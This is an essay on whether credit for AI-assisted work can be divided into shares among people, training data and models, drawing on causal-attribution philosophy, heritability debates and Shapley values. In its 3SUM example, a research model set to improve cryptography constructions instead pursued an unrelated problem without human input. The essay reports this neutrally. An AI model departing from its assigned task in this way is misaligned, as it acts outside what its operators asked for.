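# Can credit for an AI-assisted result be divided into fractions between people, training data and models?

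## What a claim about shares of credit says

When someone writes an essay, proves a theorem or makes a forecast with the help of artificial intelligence, other people often ask how much of the work came from the person, and the answer tends to be a percentage. The AI is usually a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a vast amount of existing writing, so the people who wrote that material also have some claim to credit. A *share* of credit is a number between 0 and 1 given to each contributor, and all the shares add up to 1. A contributor can be a person, a dataset, a single training example or a model. Some shares are definite, others hold only because people have agreed on a way of counting, and in some cases no number answers the question.

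### The 3SUM proof

A recent case from theoretical computer science raises most of the difficulties. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The method taught in algorithms classes takes about $n^2$ steps, and decades of work had barely improved on it. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the distance between every two points of a network, and the classical methods take about $n^3$ steps. Researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and they used those two hypotheses to build a theory of which problems are hard. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses by giving algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP, though the speedup is useless in practice for now.

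The two authors state on the first page that they did not discover the algorithm, which came from Claude, an AI model made by the company Anthropic. An Anthropic employee had set an internal research model to work on open problems in cryptography, asking it to verify and improve certain constructions. The model instead developed the new algorithm in a session of 16 million output tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. Anthropic then passed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified it, replaced one of its steps with published results, and derived a stronger version that refutes three further conjectures. They also used Claude to help with the writing and figures and to check details. Once the paper was complete, an internal Anthropic model certified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

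The chain also starts long before that session. The algorithm modifies a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses a 1981 identity of Schönhage's. The result extends to 3SUM and shortest paths through *reductions*, which are recipes for turning one problem into another. Many researchers worked these out over the years, mostly to prove that problems were hard. Vassilevska Williams wrote several of them, so she appears in the chain at least twice.

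The model was very likely *trained* on this literature. A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the formula on a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and later rounds of training reward successful answers to set tasks. None of the resulting numbers is labelled with the documents that shaped it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) points out that such models combine patterns from many documents without keeping citation links, so the originators of an idea can go uncredited. After training, a user gives the model a *prompt*, the text that sets its task (here, the cryptography task). The model then produces an output, which people may work on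 further.

### What "60% the model" could mean

Suppose a reader says the paper is 60% the model's work. Counting words would not verify this, because the authors wrote with Claude's help throughout, and word count is not what people admire in the paper.

Measuring the achievement itself looks more promising, but the model's share depends on what is measured. The paper's central method computes selected entries of a product of two matrices with a long side N and a short side D. The simple version, which is essentially what Anthropic handed over, takes about $N^2/D^{0.056}$ operations, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the authors' stronger version takes about $N^2/D^{0.063}$. Dividing the first exponent of D by the second gives the model 88% of the saving, though the true ratio would differ a little because the algorithm Anthropic shared had somewhat different numerical parameters. The stronger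 version can also answer queries about single entries as they arrive. The authors derived that part, so the model's session gets 0% if the query feature is what matters. The simple version is enough to refute both famous hypotheses, so between the model and the two authors, the model gets 100% of the refutation.

88%, 0% and 100% can all be calculated correctly from the same paper, because each is a percentage of a different quantity.

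The claim can also be read as a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have happened had something been different. This reading is probably closer to what most people have in mind. Without the model, the refutation would almost certainly not have existed in October 2026. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. But they had been working on closely related ideas, and the refutation might well have existed by 2036. "Without the model" is also vague. It could mean a world with no Claude, a world with no AI at all, or one in which the employee ran some other program that October.

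Even with those details settled, the answers do not look like shares. Without the model, there would have been no refutation that autumn. Without the work of Coppersmith and Schönhage, there very likely would have been none either, at least by this route. The same is true if the employee had never started the session. Each of the three made all the difference, so each would get 100% of the credit, for a total of 300% without counting the two authors.

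### Influence, authorship and desert

Part of the trouble is that people use the word "credit" for at least three different things.

*Causal influence* is how much something helped bring about the result. Both Schönhage's identity and the data centre's electricity supply have a great deal of it.

*Authorship* is a status that journals, universities and courts confer, and it comes with duties. Alman and Vassilevska Williams are the paper's authors and take full responsibility for its contents. Neither Claude, which discovered the central algorithm, nor Coppersmith is an author. The rules for authorship and copyright do not require anyone to measure influence first.

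*Desert* is what somebody merits in praise, prizes or money. It depends on things like skill, effort and intention, which causal influence does not require. The Anthropic employee shows the difference most clearly. The session would not have happened without that person, so their causal influence is large, but few people would award them a prize for the refutation, because they had asked for something else. Conversely, a researcher who spends years on an honest approach that fails may deserve a good deal of respect while having no influence on the eventual proof.

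A passage on laboratory automation in King (2026), *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, illustrates the same gap. To work out how much of a discovery a machine made, King insists on classifying human interventions by their significance, because replacing a reagent bottle is not the same as supplying the decisive idea. That is surely right, but the experiment fails just as completely without the reagent as without the idea. A count of what was necessary therefore treats the two alike, and distinguishing them requires a separate judgement of importance. King proposes recording who chose the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment and interpreted the result. King would also report a system's autonomy, novelty, correctness and so on separately, because a single score would conceal the trade-offs between them.

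### Who wants the numbers

The most literal reason for wanting shares of credit is to divide payment. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) sketches a market in which AI systems produce and trade scientific ideas. The originator of an idea would hold a certificate worth a proportional claim on any later reward, and logs would record each time one system built on another's hypothesis. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet has an objective way to measure an idea's impact over time. The proposal still needs fractions, because the payments from a fixed sum of money must add up to that sum.

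Universities use credit to decide hiring, promotion and grants, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes, and AI assistance makes credit hard to measure. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes subtracting from a mathematics paper every component that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a human did it by hand, and crediting what remains, such as the choice of problem or a decisive observation. Guo attaches no percentage to the remainder. That may be enough for a hiring committee, which has to compare candidates and has no sum of money to divide.

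People who build and study models have a third use for such numbers, which is to find out which training examples made a model behave as it does. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe the aim of this work as apportioning credit and blame for a model's behaviour among its training examples. An engineer assigning blame may be looking for the one mislabelled example that spoils a prediction. That example should get a negative score, which a share between 0 and 1 cannot express. The engineer also does not need the scores to add up to any particular total.

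This field also supplies a distinction that applies well beyond it, between an *estimand* and an *estimator*. The estimand is the quantity one wants to know. The effect of a training example might mean, for instance, the change in the model's prediction if somebody deleted that example and retrained the model from scratch. Retraining a large model for each of its examples would take far too much computation, so researchers use an estimator, a faster procedure that approximates the answer. The best-known estimators of this kind are influence functions, which use a formula in place of retraining.

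Replacing a bad estimator with a better one helps only if someone has defined the estimand, the quantity being estimated. Without that definition, there is no correct value for the better estimator to be closer to. For example, if software labels an essay "60% AI", we can't judge whether the number is accurate until someone has said what it is supposed to measure.

### Four tests for a well-defined share

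Ann puts 60 dollars into a pot and Ben puts in 40. Nobody disputes that Ann's share of the money is 0.6, and this share passes each of the following tests.

A claim about a contributor's share of credit assumes that such a share exists. Suppose each contributor's share is the fraction of the result that would vanish without that contributor, and the shares must add up to 1. This definition works for Ann and Ben, but no set of numbers satisfies it for the 3SUM proof. Removing any one of several contributors would remove the whole proof, so each of them would have a share of 1 and the total would exceed 1.

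The number should also be unique once the question is fully stated. Many different divisions of credit for the 3SUM proof could count as fair. One can add requirements until only one division meets them all. The most famous example of this approach is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. If the added requirements are optional, the resulting number is a convention. Conventions are acceptable, but anyone who reports such a number should state the rule that produced it.

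The number should also stay the same under changes that should not matter. Ann's share is the same in dollars and in cents. Training a model, however, involves a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines things like the order of the examples, and Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that the seed alone can significantly change an example's influence. Under Guo's subtraction rule, two mathematicians who do identical work by hand five years apart can get different credit, because the standard tools improved in between. Guo could reasonably answer that the date should matter if the purpose is to find out what humans are still needed for in mathematics. Anyone applying this test therefore has to say which changes should be irrelevant, and why.

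Finally, someone must be able to work out the number from evidence they could have. For the 60 dollars, a bank statement is enough. For the 3SUM proof, the session record can show what the model wrote and when, but no record shows what mathematicians would have done without it. For training data, Hammoudeh and Lowd note that computing one example's exact effect on a neural network can be NP-complete in the worst case, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Watermarks, which are hidden signals in AI-generated text, do not help much either. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* points out that a watermark is carried by wording, which a theorem or a bound does not have.

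A number can fail one of these tests and pass the others. The number of words Coppersmith wrote on a particular day in 1981 is definite, but nobody will ever know it. The software produces its "60% AI" figure on request, whether or not anything corresponds to it.

### Rankings and yes-or-no answers

Many questions about credit don't require dividing it into shares, and some have clear answers even when the shares can't be determined. "Did Claude discover the algorithm?" is a yes-or-no question, and the answer is yes. "Who did more to make the proof readable, the authors or the model's original session?" needs only a ranking, and the authors come first.

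A share contains more information than a ranking, so it takes more to justify. Shares of 0.7 and 0.3 show who contributed more, but a ranking doesn't determine the shares, because "the model contributed more than the authors" fits both a split of 51 to 49 and one of 99 to 1. Someone who is confident of the ranking and then writes "60%" has added a claim about proportion that the ranking doesn't support.

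Some publishers use categories instead of fractions. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), another AI-discovered result, appears on a preprint site with the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". "Primarily" presumably means more than half of the text, but neither label gives a figure for the discovery. There are separate labels for who wrote the paper and how far people understand it, whereas a single percentage would have combined the two.

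## Contributing to a result and making a difference to it

Biologists and philosophers were arguing about how much of a person's height comes from genes and how much from environment long before anyone asked how much of an essay came from a chatbot. In both cases, two very different causes produce a single result, neither would produce anything without the other, and people still want to know what percentage each contributed.

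Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, distinguishes how much each cause contributed to a result from which cause made more difference to it, two questions that people tend to confuse. Both questions have answers for some causes, but for genes and environment only the second does, and its answer depends on which alternatives one considers.

### Two forces on a particle

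Sober begins with a case where each contribution is well defined. A charged particle accelerates because gravity and an electric force act on it. Newton's law of gravitation gives the size of the gravitational force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the size of the electric force from the charges. Each force can be calculated without knowing the other. Both are in newtons, so they can be added, and dividing the total by the particle's mass gives its acceleration.

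Suppose the particle has a mass of 2 kilograms, gravity pulls it down with 3 newtons and the electric force pulls it down with 1 newton. The total force is 4 newtons, so the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared. Gravity contributes 1.5 of that and the electric force 0.5, so gravity's share is 0.75. This answer is *local*, meaning that it depends only on what happened to this particle, and not on how strong the forces are elsewhere or what else might have acted on it.

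However, even definite contributions can't always be expressed as shares between 0 and 100%. If the electric force pushes upwards instead, gravity contributes +3 newtons and electricity −1, so the total is 2 newtons and their shares are 150% and −50%.

### Jane's height

Suppose Jane is 170 centimetres tall. Her genes and her environment (food, illnesses and so on) both caused her to reach that height. But no law gives a number of centimetres for her genes alone, because nobody can grow to any height without both genes and food.

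The argument is that a cause's contribution has a definite size only if all the causes contribute amounts of the same quantity, as the two forces contribute newtons. Genes and environment have no such common quantity for height, so there is no answer to how many of Jane's 170 centimetres came from her genes. Even a complete record of every molecule in her development wouldn't provide one.

One can still ask whether Jane's genes or her environment made more difference to her height. To answer, one compares her height with what it would have been with other genes or in another environment. Sober uses a table with three sets of genes and three environments. The heights below, in centimetres, are invented.

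| | Jane's environment | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jane's genes** | 170 | 160 | 167 |
| **Genes A** | 168 | 158 | 165 |
| **Genes B** | 158 | 148 | 155 |

Suppose the alternatives are genes A and environment A. Jane would have been 2 centimetres shorter with genes A and 10 centimetres shorter with environment A, so her environment made more difference. If the alternatives are genes B and environment B, she would have been 12 centimetres shorter with those genes and 3 centimetres shorter with that environment, so her genes made more difference. Jane is the same in both comparisons, so anyone who says that her height is "mostly genetic" has to specify the alternatives.

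This table is also *additive*. Swapping Jane's genes for genes B lowers height by 12 centimetres in every environment, and a given change of environment has the same effect whatever the genes. But additivity isn't enough to divide up her height, because the table fixes the differences between genes but not the zero point from which to measure their contributions. One could credit Jane's genes with 100 centimetres and her environment with 70, then give the other genes 98 and 88 and the other environments 60 and 67, and every cell would have the right total. Crediting her genes with 20 and her environment with 150 would work just as well, with the other entries shifted to match.

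Additivity isn't necessary either, as Sober illustrates by imagining *height particles*. Suppose bodies grew by stacking up tiny units of height, some from the genes and some from the environment, and a biologist could trace the source of each one. If 100 of Jane's centimetres consisted of genetic particles, then her genes contributed 100 centimetres. This would remain true even if better food made genes release more particles, so that the effects in the table were no longer additive. The answer to the local question depends on how the result comes about in the individual case. Bodies don't grow by stacking up particles, but some things are built up this way, and words on a page may be among them.

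The effects of separate causes often don't add up to their joint effect, and the difference is called an *interaction*. The 2015 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes two students, one 6'2" and the other 4'2", each with a clone who grows up in the other student's environment. In the outcome the entry presents as most likely, both clones reach 5'8". Changing only the tall student's genes or only the environment reduces height by 6 inches, but changing both reduces it by 24, so half of the gap appears only when both change. Starting from the short student, either change alone adds 18 inches, but both together add only 24.

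### Variance in a population

Most people who put a percentage on the role of genes in a trait are using a statistical method called the *analysis of variance*. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which measures how spread out a set of numbers is. The method splits the variance of a trait in a population into a part associated with genetic differences, a part associated with environmental differences, and a remainder. The *heritability* of the trait is the genetic part divided by the total variance.

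Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, made the classic case against reading this number as a share of causation. If two men lay bricks for a wall, one can measure their contributions by counting bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Height, in Lewontin's view, is like the second wall. Scientists who can't divide an individual's height therefore divide something else, the individual's *deviation from the average*:

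$$Y-\mu = (G-\mu) + (E-\mu) + GE + e$$

Here $Y$ is the person's height and $\mu$ is the population's average height. $G$ is the average height of everyone with the same genes, $E$ is the average for everyone in the same environment, $GE$ is the interaction and $e$ is the remaining error.

This equation always balances, because $GE$ and $e$ absorb whatever the other terms miss. Its results for Jane depend on who else is in the population, even if Jane and the biology stay the same. One possible population contains only two sets of genes, Jane's and A, and two environments, Jane's and A, with the four combinations equally common. The average height is 164 centimetres, so Jane is 6 centimetres above average, and the equation assigns 1 of those to her genes and 5 to her environment. Heritability in this population is 4%. If genes B and environment B replace the A versions, Jane is 7.5 centimetres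 above average, 6 from genes and 1.5 from environment, and heritability is 94%.

Lewontin goes further for traits with strong interactions between genes and environment. The genetic part of their variance depends on which environments are common, and the environmental part depends on which genes are common, so that "the appearance of the separation of causes is a pure illusion". Giving everyone the same environment can even increase the total variance, if genetic differences matter more in that environment. Lewontin wanted biologists to study the *norm of reaction* instead, the full table of how organisms with each set of genes develop in each environment. For fruit fly larvae at three temperatures, the survival curves of different genotypes crossed repeatedly, so the best genotype at one temperature wasn't the best at another.

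Lewontin makes an exception for additive traits, where he says the analysis can reveal how the causes work. He is right about the differences in centimetres, which carry over from one population to the next, but not about the percentages. The heritability in Jane's table went from 4% to 94% even though the table is additive.

Lewontin pointed out in 1974 that a trait can have a heritability of 100% and still respond completely to a change in the environment. Doctors can treat some inherited disorders of metabolism, for example. The point mattered in practice because some people had argued from the high heritability of IQ scores that spending more on schools was pointless.

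### Defences of heritability

Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, sets out the philosopher Neven Sesardic's defence of heritability against its critics. Sesardic's main point is that a causal claim doesn't have to hold everywhere to be causal. If genetic differences produce differences in height among people who actually exist, in the environments they live in, then the analysis has identified a cause. Sesardic adds that results should carry over to similar environments, that additive traits are less rare than Lewontin supposed, and that heritability is useful in research.

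Oftedal accepts the main point and illustrates it with a keyboard. Pressing a key moves the cursor only because of the computer's wiring and software. We ordinarily hold those fixed and call the keypress the cause, and we aren't wrong to. Lewontin worries about what happens when somebody changes the wiring. Oftedal is less convinced by the rest of the argument, because it's hard to tell whether two environments are similar in the ways that matter, and neither side has much evidence on how often complex human traits are additive.

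The defenders face a harder problem when genes and environments are correlated. Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, discuss an imaginary country that refuses to send red-haired children to school, so those children read badly. Because genes cause red hair, a conventional analysis would attribute the low reading scores to genes. Lynch and Bourrat argue that the variation should count as genetic, because the causal chain starts with a genetic difference. They think this seems outrageous to most people at first only because people hear "genetic" as "unchangeable" or as a verdict on who is to blame. Sesardic (2003), in *Heritability and indirect causation*, likewise holds that objections based on such indirect effects misunderstand the methods of behaviour genetics.

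The rule is consistent, but a reformer could just as consistently count the effect as environmental, because opening the schools would remove it. A similar question arises when experienced programmers choose better AI models than beginners do. Under Lynch and Bourrat's rule, the extra quality from the better model would be credited to the programmer whose skill led to the choice, but under another rule it would be credited to the model.

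Freese's view in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation* (2006) seems right. Freese agrees with Lewontin that people constantly misread heritability as "x% due to genes", but thinks Lewontin was wrong to call the estimates useless, because they meaningfully describe a population. A later causal reading, *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, treats the dependence on the population as a matter of degree, because the link between genes and trait may hold in many circumstances or only in a few. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology sided with Lewontin as of 2015, with a few dissenters. The dispute is about how much we can learn about causes from a number that describes a population. None of these defences gives us a way to divide Jane's 170 centimetres.

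### When either cause would have been enough

Difference-making has a separate problem that doesn't depend on units. Suppose Holmes and Watson each poison Moriarty's tea, neither knowing about the other. Holmes puts in 2 grams, Watson puts in 1, and 1 gram is lethal. If either had put in nothing, Moriarty would still have died. So neither of them made a difference to whether he died, though together they killed him.

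Holmes supplied two thirds of the poison, and that fraction is definite because the dose can be measured in grams. It doesn't follow that Holmes did two thirds of the killing, because the death can't be measured in grams.

The total was 300% for the 3SUM proof, because several contributors each made all the difference, but here it is 0%. It is also 0% when someone asks two chatbots to check a proof and both raise the same correct objection, or when a model's training data contain two copies of the same document.

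Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that handles redundancy better. A contributor may not be decisive as things stand, but would become decisive if enough other things were different. Let $k$ be the smallest number of such changes. The contributor's *degree of responsibility* is then

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

and it is 0 for anything that isn't a cause of the result in the first place. Holmes becomes decisive as soon as one other fact changes, namely Watson's gram of poison. So $k$ is 1 and Holmes has a degree of 1/2, and so does Watson.

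Their leading example is an election with 11 voters. If Mr. B wins 11–0, changing any single vote would not have changed the result. But if five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for him would have been decisive. So $k$ is 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters is decisive, so $k$ is 0 and each has a degree of 1. This fits the intuition that a voter in a landslide is less responsible than a voter in a close race.

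These degrees lie between 0 and 1 but don't have to add up to 1, so they aren't shares. They add up to 6 in the 6–5 election and to 11/6, or about 1.83, in the 11–0 election. For Holmes and Watson the sum happens to be 1.

One could turn the degrees into shares by dividing each by the total. Each winning voter then gets 1/11 in the landslide and 1/6 in the close election, which is one divided by the number of people who voted for Mr. B. These shares no longer reflect how far each voter was from being decisive, which the measure was supposed to capture. The same procedure would give the data centre's electricity supplier as much credit as Claude for the 3SUM proof.

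The degrees also depend on how we describe the situation. Chockler and Halpern discuss Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. A description that leaves out the order of arrival gives each of them a degree of 1/2. A description that includes it gives Billy 0 and Suzy either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether we may consider a scenario in which Billy's perfectly aimed throw misses. So the total is either 1 or 1/2. They prefer the more detailed description, but a follow-up, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), concedes that there isn't necessarily a "right" model of a situation.

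None of this measures desert, and Chockler and Halpern don't claim that it does. Their definitions deliberately leave out intentions. They separately define an agent's *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility the agent should expect to have, given what the agent believes before acting. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10. The blame adds up to 1 only because all ten have the same, correct beliefs about the odds. A marksman who was wrongly certain of having a blank would have a blame of 0.

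### A person and a language model

Sober's argument applies to AI with little change. When someone types a prompt and a language model returns an essay, the model computes the probabilities of each next token by combining the text so far with its own internal numbers. The prompt and the model never supply separate amounts of the essay. As with the mortar and the bricks, we therefore can't say how much of the essay's quality came from the prompt in the way we can separate the contributions of gravity and electricity.

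We can still ask which made more difference, and there are good experiments on this. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for an image generator. People who used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 wrote longer prompts and got closer to the target than people who used the older DALL-E 2. To separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the model, the researchers also ran each group's prompts through the other group's model. The table gives the gain in average similarity to the target, compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

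| | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts written for DALL-E 2** | 0 | +0.0084 |
| **Prompts written for DALL-E 3** | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues report that about half of the improvement came from the model and half from people adapting their prompts. They calculate this by upgrading the model first, which adds 0.0084, and then the prompts, which adds the rest. In the same table, upgrading the prompts first adds only 0.0020, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and upgrading the model then adds 0.0144. In that order, 88% of the improvement comes from the model and 12% from the prompts.

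Either order is valid. The half-and-half figure measures how much a company would lose by buying the new model and keeping its old prompts, but it is not the only valid measure of the prompts' share. More than a third of the gain is an interaction that appears only when both the model and the prompts change, and the data don't show which of them should get credit for it. The table also covers only the improvement from one model to the next, so it doesn't divide credit for any particular picture between the person and DALL-E 3.

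Other researchers have applied the analysis of variance to language models, and Lewontin's warnings apply to their results. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 10 prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and ran each combination 100 times. For the originality of the ideas, the choice of model accounted for 41% of the variance, the prompt for 36%, the interaction between them for 12%, and chance variation between runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, the model accounted for 51% and the prompt for only 4%. The shares were quite different for two measures of the same outputs, though this is not too surprising, because none of the prompts was about quantity.

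These percentages do add up to 100, but they describe only those 12 models and 10 prompts. Four of the prompts were small variations on the plain instruction, such as one with added typing errors, and they produced about as much originality as the plain version. Had Haase and colleagues used only prompts like these, the prompt's 36% would presumably have been much smaller. How much the model matters also depends on the prompt. Under a prompt that described the model as the most creative person on the planet, the variance between models was three times as large as under the plain instruction. Grok 4.1 ranked first on that prompt and as low as eleventh on others.

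The study carefully describes its results as variance explained, but it is easy to slip from there into talk of contributions. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) runs a similar analysis on the scores that models assign to possible next tokens, and calls the resulting percentages a "contribution rate". These percentages measure how much the scores vary when one swaps the template around a question, compared with how much they vary when one swaps the question itself. They don't show that the template produced most of the answer, though a reader could easily conclude that from the name.

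Words can serve as a common currency for some purposes. If a person writes 300 words of a report and a chatbot writes the other 700, the person's share of the words is 0.3. The words play the role of Sober's height particles. The count is definite because one can see who wrote each word, even if the chatbot would have written something different after a different opening.

But the count measures only shares of the wording. A 20-word prompt that contains the key idea may leave no words in the final text. An editor who improves a report by cutting 200 of the chatbot's words has added none. Words in an essay are roughly like the grams in the Moriarty example. They don't each contribute equally to an argument's quality, and one misplaced "not" in a 1,000-word essay can make the other 999 words much less valuable.

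Bits, the units of information, look more promising because they can in principle measure how much a choice narrowed down the outcome rather than how much space it takes up. But the number of bits depends on what else might have happened. A "yes" from someone who approves half of all drafts carries 1 bit, while a "yes" from someone who approves 99% of them carries about 0.014 bits, even if both are responding to the same draft. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues point out in *Measuring causal specificity* that their information-based measure for causes in biology isn't well defined until one specifies how probable each state of the cause is. In Jane's table, this would mean giving each row a probability.

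Bits of information don't reliably add up, either. Suppose a person and a program each pick heads or tails at random, and the output is "match" or "no match". Knowing only one of the choices gives 0 bits about the output. Knowing both gives 1 bit, and there is no fact about whether the person or the program supplied it.

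## The Shapley value and the choice of a baseline

When credit depends on the order of counting, an obvious remedy is to average the credit over every order. In the DALL-E experiment by Jahani and colleagues, the better model got 51% or 88% of the credit for the improvement, depending on the order. Averaging the two gives the model about 70% and the prompts about 30%.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published this rule in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players wins together. The shares always add up to the total, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility. But the total is the difference between what the group achieved and a *baseline*, which is what would have happened without any of them. People can reasonably disagree about the baseline for work done with AI, and the shares change with it.

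### Averaging over every order

The rule needs a *value function*, written $v(S)$, which gives the quality of the result if only the contributors in group $S$ took part. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the employees arrive one at a time, Dana's *marginal contribution* is the amount the day's profit rises when Dana joins the group already there. Dana's *Shapley value* is the average marginal contribution over every possible order of arrival.

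For contributor $i$ among $n$ contributors, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all contributors and $|S|$ is the number of contributors in $S$. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

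This rule produces shares in both cases where simple difference-making failed. Suppose the 3SUM proof needed exactly three contributors: Claude, the mathematics from the early 1980s and the employee who started the session. The proof is only produced once the last of them arrives, so the last one gets all the credit. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3 instead of 100%. In the Holmes and Watson case, Moriarty dies as soon as the first poisoner arrives, so the first one gets all the credit. Each is first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2 instead of 0%, even though Holmes used twice as much poison.

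### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Shapley's rule is popular largely because of a theorem. It is the only rule that meets four requirements, or *axioms*:

- *Efficiency*: the credits add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the group with nobody in it.
- *Symmetry*: two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- *Dummy*: a contributor who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
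- *Additivity*: if a result has two parts whose values add up, like two papers of an exam, each contributor's credit for the whole is the sum of their credits for the parts.

Many texts, including *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), state the theorem for cases where $v(\varnothing)$ is zero. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) writes it with $v(\varnothing)$ subtracted. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but the baseline is easy to overlook in the first.

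With two contributors, a person H and a model M, the proof takes only a few lines. Measure everything from the baseline, so that the empty group scores zero. Any value function is then the sum of three simple ones. In one of them, the person produces $v(H)-v(\varnothing)$ whether or not the model is there. The model adds nothing, so the person must get all of it. Another is the same with the roles reversed. In the last, nothing happens unless both are there, and then they produce the interaction

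$$I=v(HM)-v(H)-v(M)+v(\varnothing)$$

The two are interchangeable here, so each must get half. By additivity, the person's total credit is $v(H)-v(\varnothing)+I/2$, and no other number meets all four requirements. Sarpong and Commey sketch the general proof, which works the same way, using one simple value function for every possible group.

So the rule splits the interaction equally between the person and the model. In the simple case where both are needed, it does this because nothing distinguishes them, not because anyone has found that they were equally responsible.

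Additivity is probably the easiest of the four axioms to do without. With two contributors, dividing the total in proportion to what each achieves alone satisfies the other three axioms (if neither can achieve anything alone, they split the total equally). It breaks additivity, because a contributor's credits for two exam papers need not add up to their credit for the whole exam. That is a good reason to prefer Shapley's rule, but I doubt that most people who ask for a percentage have any view about additivity.

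A larger gap is that the theorem takes the value function $v$ as given. For each $v$, exactly one division meets the axioms, but the theorem doesn't determine which $v$ to use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several methods that all rely on Shapley's theorem but give very different answers to the same question, which they think makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is a little harsh, since the theorem does rule out every other way of dividing a given $v$. But two people who both cite the theorem can still report different shares for the same work if they choose different value functions.

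### A person and a model

With two contributors there are only two orders of arrival, so the person's Shapley value is

$$\phi_H=\tfrac12\bigl[v(H)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(HM)-v(M)\bigr]$$

Dividing by the total, $v(HM)-v(\varnothing)$, and rearranging gives the person's share:

$$\text{human share}=\frac12+\frac{v(H)-v(M)}{2\,\bigl[v(HM)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]}$$

The model's Shapley value is the same as the person's with H and M swapped. Subtracting it from the person's value leaves $v(H)-v(M)$, so whoever does better alone always gets more credit. The joint result and the baseline affect only how far the shares are from one half. If the model does better alone and the pair beats the baseline, the person can never get more than half, even if they are very good at getting good work out of the model.

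Raising the baseline reduces both contributors' credit by the same amount. The gap between them stays the same but becomes a larger fraction of the remaining total, so their shares move further from one half.

If neither the person nor the model can produce anything alone, then $v(H)$ and $v(M)$ both equal the baseline, and each gets exactly half the credit, whatever they did. When an essay requires both a prompt and a language model, someone who typed "essay on the French Revolution please" gets 50%, and so does someone who spent three months in an archive and put the findings into the prompt. Jane's height likewise requires both genes and an environment, so the rule assigns 85 of her 170 centimetres to each. It would split everyone else's height equally too, so the equal split is not a finding about human growth.

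### 396 multiple-choice questions

The formula is more informative when the person and the model can each do the task alone, and researchers have measured all the quantities it needs except the baseline. In *ChatBench* (2025), Chang, Anderson and Hofman recruited people online to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. They randomly assigned each person one of two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), Riedl and Weidmann analysed the answers that 667 of these people gave to 396 questions.

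People alone got 55.5% of the questions right. GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by 16, which puts joint accuracy at about 79.5% and 71.5%. (Averaging the results by subject in Chang and colleagues' tables gives about 78% with GPT-4o and between 69% and 73% with Llama. Using those figures would change the shares below by no more than about a percentage point.)

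The baseline is the score with neither the person nor the model. It could be zero, because nobody would have answered, or 25%, because each question has four options and blind guessing gets a quarter of them right.

| | Baseline 0% | Baseline 25% |
|---|---|---|
| **Human share with GPT-4o** | 40% | 36% |
| **Human share with Llama** | 62% | 68% |
| **Interaction with GPT-4o** | −47 points | −22 points |
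| **Interaction with Llama** | −23 points | +2 points |

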